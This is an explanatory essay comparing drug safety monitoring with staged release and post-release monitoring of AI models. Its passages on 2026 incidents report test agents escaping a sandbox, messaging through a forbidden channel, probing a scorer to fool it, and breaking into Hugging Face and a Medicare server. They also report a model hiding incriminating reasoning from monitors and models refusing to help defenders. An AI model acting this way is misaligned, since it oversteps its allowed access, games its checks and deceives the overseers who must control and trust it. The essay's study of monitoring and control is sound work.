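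Some models are only ever used internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and other internal work and did not plan to release. A rule that required tests only before public release would not apply to it. In the risk report that covered this model, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also became less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

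### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype could hack, with their refusals reduced so that the test would show their full ability. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype.

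METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had sent one another 70,000 messages through a channel they weren't supposed to use, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets.

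| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July | The main attack began, reaching its peak from 11 to 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
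| 19–20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

OpenAI learned about the breach a week after it happened. But its staff had seen the first warning about six weeks before the main attack, and a monitor had issued another warning 11 days before it. This stage had a limited group and at least some measurement, but no rule requiring a stop after a genuine warning. Waiting may also have made the problem worse, since OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

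The models also had weaker safeguards inside the company than they would have had outside it. Without its public safeguards, OpenAI had to rely almost entirely on the sealed environment. It later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. Drug companies, by contrast, watch the first few volunteers most closely.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Such a duty might not have covered the model most responsible for the breach, because it was a prototype that was never on the market.

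In the weeks that followed, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 continued to treat its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet, according to Nolan. A model may behave better than usual when its situation looks like a test, but it may also do real damage if it mistakes live systems for a test.

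### Pauses and a new stopping rule

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. This was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the new safeguards weren't a response to Hugging Face alone. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks.

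OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the more lasting change, a rule for when to pause. Monitors now check the training and evaluation of the company's stronger models whenever those models use tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This removes the option staff had in June to review a genuine warning of that severity and carry on.

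OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. That is a large increase, but it shortens *L*, the time between harm and the first sign of it. However, the 30 minutes start only when a monitor detects something, so the rule does not help with behaviour that the monitors miss.

Nolan reports that Anthropic built a similar system, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. By November, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Each company had chosen the length of its own pause after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead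 of ad hoc decisions.

### GPT-2 and release by size

Staged release to the public first meant releasing a model in increasing sizes. In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was limiting the model's strength rather than the number of users, much as early drug trials raise the dose in steps.

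In May OpenAI also published samples of text from all four model sizes. Researchers could use them to study bias and to train people and software to recognise machine-written text. This gave them six months to examine the largest model's writing before anyone could download the model.

OpenAI released each larger version about three months after the last, whatever it learned along the way. If the May version had proved harmful, OpenAI could have held back the August one, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Staging by size still makes sense for open weights, because a developer can't restrict who uses a file once it is public. With a hosted model, the developer can instead limit the users or the features, and can later withdraw access.

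### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Far fewer flaws passed each step of that work than the model had flagged.

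| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Sent to maintainers (175 of them unchecked) | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The first stage showed that finding flaws now took less time than the work that followed, in which people had to confirm and report each flaw, then write and distribute a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. One was that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained.

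This did affect the second stage. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards getting them fixed, and said that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Yet a week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. The partners' experience with patching could not have shown whether those safeguards worked. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, according to the programme's main page, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

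By November the 90 days had long passed for the early reports, but few fixes were known. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in early September. Over the same two months, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding sat unused, the more likely someone else was to find the same flaw first.

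The 217 fixes don't show everything the programme achieved, because they appear to cover only open-source projects and leave out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own code. Most of the 37,966 findings were unpublished, and many were unchecked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 5,276 public findings that were valid and not duplicates, of which 217 is about 4 percent. Later that month Anthropic counted 629 patches among 5,087 flaws, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Most of the open-source flaws were still unpatched by either count. The ledger is updated only occasionally, which may explain some of the difference between the counts.

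By October Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate findings. That month it tried to speed up the checking with a scanner that lets maintainers check findings themselves. This removed a bottleneck at Anthropic partly by passing the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 34 reports by early November. He had rejected 19, rated six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

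In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Mozilla's tenfold increase is some evidence in the model's favour, but the two counts came from different versions of Firefox, and the team may have worked harder on the second. Anthropic could test this by giving matched teams different models but the same code and number of hours.

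### Keeping a limited group limited

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had used it regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

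No one reported any damage, but the episode weakens the assumption that a developer knows who is in its first group. Each added organisation brings its own staff and contractors. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking access in a given month. The chance of at least one leak is then 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with the 200 that Glasswing had after June. Whatever the true figure, the chance of a leak rises as the group grows, so later stages need better security as well as better safeguards. Anthropic required the organisations it added in June to meet its security standards before joining.

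### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

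OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had proof they were needed, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had agreed to slow one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

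OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that in further testing Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, it refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

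OpenAI had also turned the Hugging Face incident into a test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its public safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is the clearest case in the record of one stage changing the next, because a failure during internal use became a test for the next model. The result is weaker evidence about real use, because Astra often recognises tests and may have left the targets alone for that reason.

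OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first, while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed". OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking ability to a small group of alpha testers, and planned to extend it next to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The release of GPT-5.6 had begun with a government-approved preview.

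The alpha testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. That condition is vague, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the model had met it. The testers also started at the public launch, so their experience could affect only the later widening. The evidence for the public version had to come from OpenAI's earlier tests and internal use.

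OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to every customer use of Astra that involves tools. But it also reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also uses monitoring to learn what happens in each stage, so if this trend continues, a stage in which monitoring finds no problems will become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

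### What trusted users cannot reveal

A developer can learn a lot about false alarms and slow patching from 50 security teams repairing their own software, but very little about what a criminal would try. Even if none of the 50 partners misuses the product, up to 6 percent of similar organisations might, according to the rule of three. That limit does not apply to people the developer would have turned away.

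A developer can fill part of this gap by paying skilled attackers to try to break the safeguards while the trusted users do their jobs. It can also watch 50 customers much more closely than 50 million. A stage may be worthwhile even if it produces no evidence about attackers, because the trusted users can repair flaws in the meantime. The developer then has to judge the stage by those repairs. A few weeks without incident among the trusted users would not be a reason to trust the general public with the same access.

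Trusted users also don't experience the safeguards as other users do. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused to help when Hugging Face tried to use them against the July attack, and the company turned to a Chinese open-source model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would also sometimes block legitimate work. The first stage with ordinary customers should therefore measure wrongful refusals as well as misuse.

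### Harms slower than the stage

TGN1412 injured people within hours, so a one-day gap between the first volunteer and the rest would have been enough to reveal the harm. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first sign of trouble and the main attack. If a developer starts with 1,000 users and multiplies the number by ten every two weeks, a harm that takes six weeks to appear will show up when the product has a million users. If the number doubles every two weeks instead, the product will have 8,000 users by then. Adding fewer users at each stage can therefore limit how many people are exposed, even when the developer can't make the stages longer.

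No stage can be long enough to reveal every harm, and each week of waiting has downsides. A developer can limit those downsides by continuing to monitor the first group after admitting the second, so that the earliest users are always several weeks ahead of the rest. It can also reserve the longest stages for models that add a new ability, because an update that performs slightly better than a model already on sale gives attackers little they don't already have.

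### Who gets to go first

Glasswing's first partners included Microsoft and Nvidia. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) noted that an uninvited Discord group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A company that chooses who gets early access also has to satisfy its customers. According to Forlini, OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

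It makes sense to start with large firms because repairing software that everyone uses protects even people who have never heard of the programme. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The second stage also reached beyond technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that it included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and 200 partners are at most 0.2 percent of that number. A local hospital benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but nobody in the programme is checking software the hospital wrote itself.

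### When rivals catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, and said it surpassed Anthropic's best models. Astra's safeguards kept attackers from getting the full benefit, but the next rival model may come without them.

Staged release is less useful if the lead it gives defenders is too short for them to act. Five days after Astra's release, Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 fixes to open-source software. Fixes then arrived at 15 in eight weeks, and at that pace maintainers would need almost 50 years to deal with the 4,866 flaws already reported to them. The ledger probably misses many repairs, but a few extra months of exclusive access would hardly reduce the backlog. Paying people to check reports and write patches would do more, and a developer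 could have them ready before the first partner gets the model.

From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw before the details become public, instead of the usual 90. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, so 30 days should be enough for a maintainer with a single report, but probably not for a volunteer who receives dozens at once.

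## Finding harm after release

Once a drug or an AI model is in general use, the people looking for harm can no longer choose who uses it or watch those users closely. They depend on reports from users and doctors, or on records kept for other purposes. Drug regulators have long relied on voluntary reports, and the case of the painkiller Vioxx showed how much these can miss. AI developers have far more detailed records of how people use their products, but they know much less about what happens to those people afterwards.

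### Searching voluntary reports

Fifteen reports of a suspected side effect led to RotaShield's suspension. But regulators can't calculate a rate of harm from such reports, because nobody files one when a drug causes no harm. Analysts instead check whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug and 500,000 about all other drugs (the numbers are invented):

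| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | *A* = 22 | *B* = 978 |
| All other drugs | *C* = 1,000 | *D* = 499,000 |

The ratio is (*A*/*B*) ÷ (*C*/*D*), or *AD*/*BC*, which here is 11.2. To get the 95 percent confidence interval, analysts multiply and divide the ratio by *e* raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/*A* + 1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*), which gives 7.3 to 17.2. Under the rule in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, a ratio is statistically significant if the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this pair would count as a signal.

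A signal is a reason to investigate. A drug for liver disease would attract many reports of liver failure even if it were harmless, because the people who take it already have liver disease. Chance also produces signals. A regulator that checked 10,000 harmless drug-event pairs would expect this test to flag about 250 of them.

### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of adverse drug reactions that go unreported. The median estimate was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. If a regulator receives 100 reports, the actual number of reactions might therefore be about 560 (if 82 percent go unreported) or 5,000 (if 98 percent do).

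Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85 percent still went unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is hard to overlook because the skin comes away in sheets, but only 4 percent of 674 Canadian episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites an Australian hospital where staff reported 72 percent of severe skin reactions, so the local routine seems to matter a great deal.

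Under-reporting doesn't necessarily distort the odds ratio. If doctors report 6 percent of every kind of reaction, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and only its confidence interval widens. The ratio is misleading when doctors report some reactions much less often than others, and they are least likely to report reactions they don't suspect the drug caused.

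### Why heart attacks are harder to spot than liver failure

Suppose heart attacks make up 2 percent of the reports about other drugs, and liver failure makes up 0.2 percent. Among 1,000 reports about the new drug, a regulator would expect 20 heart attacks and two cases of liver failure even if the drug caused neither. The next table adds 20 or five extra reports of each, keeping the total at 1,000.

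| Extra reports because of the drug | Odds ratio for liver failure (95% interval) | Odds ratio for heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 (7.3 to 17.2) | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| 5 | 3.5 (1.7 to 7.4) | 1.3 (0.8 to 1.9) |

Five extra reports of a condition stand out when two were expected, but not when 20 were. Doctors are also less likely to report the extra cases when the condition is a heart attack. If a 74-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, age and arthritis are obvious explanations, whereas sudden liver failure in a healthy person makes a doctor ask about new medicines. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore recommends health records for studying heart disease and cancer, and considers voluntary reports adequate for rare reactions that drugs typically cause.

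Voluntary reports therefore work worst for the harms that can injure the most people. In the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal, the drug caused about 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, 320 times the rate of liver damage from bromfenac. Yet bromfenac was off the market within a year, while Vioxx was sold for more than five years.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) on 20 May 1999. Merck sold it as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs of its kind. Merck tested that advantage in its VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, but more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

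In June 2000, Merck sent the FDA the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen. About 0.5 percent of the Vioxx patients (roughly 20 people) had had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients (four people). The investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone could not rule that out. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin, which prevents fewer than half.

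The FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to ask for another safety trial, but it did not. It settled for a label warning, which appeared in April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted the results. The FDA generally had no power to order a new safety study of an approved drug until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

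In September 2004, a Merck trial called APPROVe showed more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken Vioxx for over 18 months than among those given a placebo. The trial was designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Merck withdrew the drug that month, by which time more than 80 million people had taken it.

Voluntary reports contributed little to detecting the link between Vioxx and heart attacks. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's global collection of reports. The link crossed their threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the reports, 93 percent had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the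 risk had become public. New reports surged in 2006 and again in 2008, which Patadia and colleagues attribute to publicity, and they suggest that lawsuits may also have encouraged reporting.

Their search may make the reporting system look slower than it was. The first report they found of a heart attack with Vioxx as the suspected cause was from late 2003, but the FDA had been writing about suspected heart problems since early 2001. The search terms they list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed earlier reports.

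### Searching health records

Researchers can also look for harm in records that hospitals, doctors and insurers already keep. Regulators began doing this routinely partly because of Vioxx. In 2008 the FDA created Sentinel, which by 2016 covered medical and pharmacy data on 178 million people. The data stay with the insurers and health systems that collected them. The FDA writes a query, for example to count heart attacks among new users of two painkillers, and each organisation runs it on its own records and sends back summary results. Because the same insurer often pays for both the prescription and the hospital stay, its records can link the two even if nobody suspected the drug.

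Several teams have used old records to estimate when such a system would have detected the heart attack risk from Vioxx. Patadia and colleagues used databases covering 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use as at other times (confidence interval 2.8 to 6.7). The ratio later settled at around two.

One analysis in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' records to compare 3,218 users of Vioxx (rofecoxib) who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Data from the first three years after launch were enough to reveal the harm, with an estimated 46 percent increase in risk. The estimate from the first two years was similar,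 at 48 percent, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

The researchers then compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. A person's genes, sex and long-standing illnesses are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference. This method revealed the harm after two years. But it may exaggerate the risk because Vioxx use was growing, so patients were more likely to be taking it just before the event than earlier, even if it did nothing to the heart.

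*The Tell-Tale Heart* looked for harm from Vioxx without identifying who had taken it. It found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals rose sharply within eight months of the drug's launch and were 18.5 percent higher while it was on sale. Admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern, which makes a general change in hospital use a less likely explanation. But a rise and fall in admissions that matches a drug's sales is still weak evidence that the drug caused it.

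All these researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick out Vioxx and its harm from thousands of pairs of drugs and harms, many of them false alarms. Patadia and colleagues note that their method does not correct for differences between patients, and that records can take six months to a year to become available. Allowing for these limits, health records would probably have revealed the problem in 2001 or 2002.

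By then the FDA had had the VIGOR results for at least a year. Records would have been most useful for settling the argument about naproxen. The European analysis compared Vioxx with no Vioxx, so a protective effect of naproxen could hardly explain a fourfold difference. Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004 largely because Merck and the FDA accepted a comforting explanation of the VIGOR results, and better monitoring solves only part of that problem.

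### How many people Vioxx harmed

Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. David Graham estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide, which is 80 million users multiplied by 16 per 1,000. This assumes that everyone took the drug for as long as the trial's patients, some of whom took it for three years. If the average user took it for six months and harm grew in proportion to time, the total would be about 210,000. But the rate of 16 per 1,000 applies to patients with no history of heart disease, and many ordinary users were sicker.

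The two British analyses used the same doctors' records, but their results differed greatly because of their methods. Over the whole period, comparing patients with each other gave an 18 percent increase in risk, while comparing patients with themselves gave 83 percent. The first figure implies that Vioxx caused about 15 percent of the events among current users, and the second implies about 45 percent.

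### Studies that companies owe

When a regulator sees a possible but uncertain sign of harm, it can ask the company for a new study. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies that companies had to run, or had agreed to run, on drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, just over half were complete and about a fifth had not begun. The FDA allows many years for some studies, so an unfinished one isn't always late. But patients were taking all of these drugs in the meantime, and the studies that hadn't begun had produced no evidence about harm.

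Only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers tools that predict or diagnose, not chatbots. These tools can become less accurate even if no one changes them, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

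To notice the decline, someone has to check whether the tool's answers were right, and the information needed is often late, expensive or unavailable. A large decline in one group of patients can also have little effect on average accuracy. If a tool is right 90 percent of the time and its accuracy drops to 70 percent for a tenth of patients, its overall accuracy is still 88 percent.

### Watching how people use AI models

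When customers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record nearly everything they type and the model's answers, though some business customers have contracts that bar the developer from keeping their data. No drug company has such a complete record of how people use its product. There are far too many conversations for staff to read, so developers use AI models to sort them by topic and flag suspicious ones.

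Developers who monitor how their models are used can catch misuse that victims haven't noticed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had spotted the activity in September, closed the accounts and warned the targets.

Like reports of drug reactions, published reports of AI misuse include only the cases that somebody noticed. No one has estimated how much AI misuse goes undetected, as Hazell and Shakir did for unreported drug reactions. A developer could start by hiring testers to misuse the live service in agreed ways without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 30 of 50 planted campaigns, the developer would know that it misses roughly two in five campaigns of that kind, although real criminals may hide better than testers.

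It is hard to tell whether a product caused a harm that is also common among people who don't use it. This applies to AI logs as much as to reports of heart attacks in people taking a drug. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Many of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have been better off for talking to it. OpenAI can't tell from the logs which users, if any, the model made worse, and it usually doesn't learn what they did after closing the app.

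### The GPT-4o update

Users can report a fault quickly if it is easy to see. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. People posted examples online within hours, including one in which the model seemed to congratulate a user for stopping their medication.

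In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what it knew before releasing the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

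The trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The sycophancy may also have come partly from training on what users liked. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and thought this had weakened another training signal that limited sycophancy.

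OpenAI monitored complaints about the model's flattery over the weekend, changed its standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April. It took three days to confirm the flattery, compared with years for the harm from Vioxx, largely because users could see the flattery in the model's replies. If the same model had given subtly worse advice about money, each user would have seen one plausible answer, and few would have complained.

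### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A complete record is of little use if nobody reads it. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an unreleased internal one without the usual safeguards, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and used it to read program files and write a small test file.

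| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | About 36 hours |
| From the email's arrival to word reaching the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach only by going back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had evidently kept the relevant logs, but no alarm prompted anyone to check them in June. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in in July. It then sent its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff found it during a daily check of the inbox.

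Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent read patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). The government was also looking into three other systems that the agent might have reached. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

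OpenAI says it told nobody in June because it didn't know. That is believable, but it explains only the first delay in the table. For the four weeks after 12 August, OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server, while the agency that could close it was unaware of it. Anyone else might have found the hole during that time.

### Duties to report AI incidents

California and the European Union have set deadlines for reporting such incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The EU's AI Act requires reports without undue delay, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines in days. American drug companies have had a similar deadline for decades.

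| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline after it learns of the event |
|---|---|---|
| US drug rules | A serious side effect that is not on the label | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
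| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The drug and AI rules set similar reporting deadlines but have different triggers. A drug company must report a serious reaction that a doctor suspects the drug caused, without first deciding whether it did. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires that someone has already died or been hurt, or that a catastrophic danger has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if that greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met none of these conditions. The EU's duty might not have applied either, since the agent, like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, was never on the market. Australia had no AI law of its own, although Information Age reports that the government plans one for 2027.

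If OpenAI had followed the EU's five-day limit anyway, the Australian agency would have heard by 17 August instead of 10 September. No deadline in the table would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the incident, because the deadlines start only then. A developer that rarely checks its logs therefore has fewer incidents to report. To change that, a law would have to set a deadline for developers to review what their agents have done, as OpenAI's own 30-minute rule for alerts now does in part.

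### Linking use to outcomes

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that no single group of auditors has complete information about an AI system. The developer's teams have the most access to the model, while outside researchers and ordinary users notice failures that controlled tests don't produce. All of these groups have trouble finding out what happened to people after they used the model.

| Source of evidence | What it records about use | What it records about outcomes |
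|---|---|---|
| Voluntary drug reports | Only cases someone chose to report | What the doctor or patient noticed |
| Health records | Prescriptions | Diagnoses, hospital stays, often deaths |
| Logs of a hosted AI model | Nearly every request and answer | Very little after the conversation ends |
| Open weights | Nothing the developer can see | Nothing the developer can see |

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that chest pain is probably indigestion, and the user has a heart attack that night. The developer's log contains a polite, plausible answer, and the hospital's record of the heart attack doesn't mention the chatbot. Sentinel can connect a drug with a heart attack because the same insurer receives bills for both, but no organisation holds both the chatbot log and the hospital record.

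A developer could ask a random sample of users for permission to contact them a month later. It could then compare outcomes for those who followed the model's medical advice with outcomes for those who asked similar questions and saw a doctor. Hospitals could note in a patient's record which AI tool contributed to a decision, as they already note which drug the patient received. Both would take effort and raise privacy problems, because they link people's conversations or care to what happens to them later.

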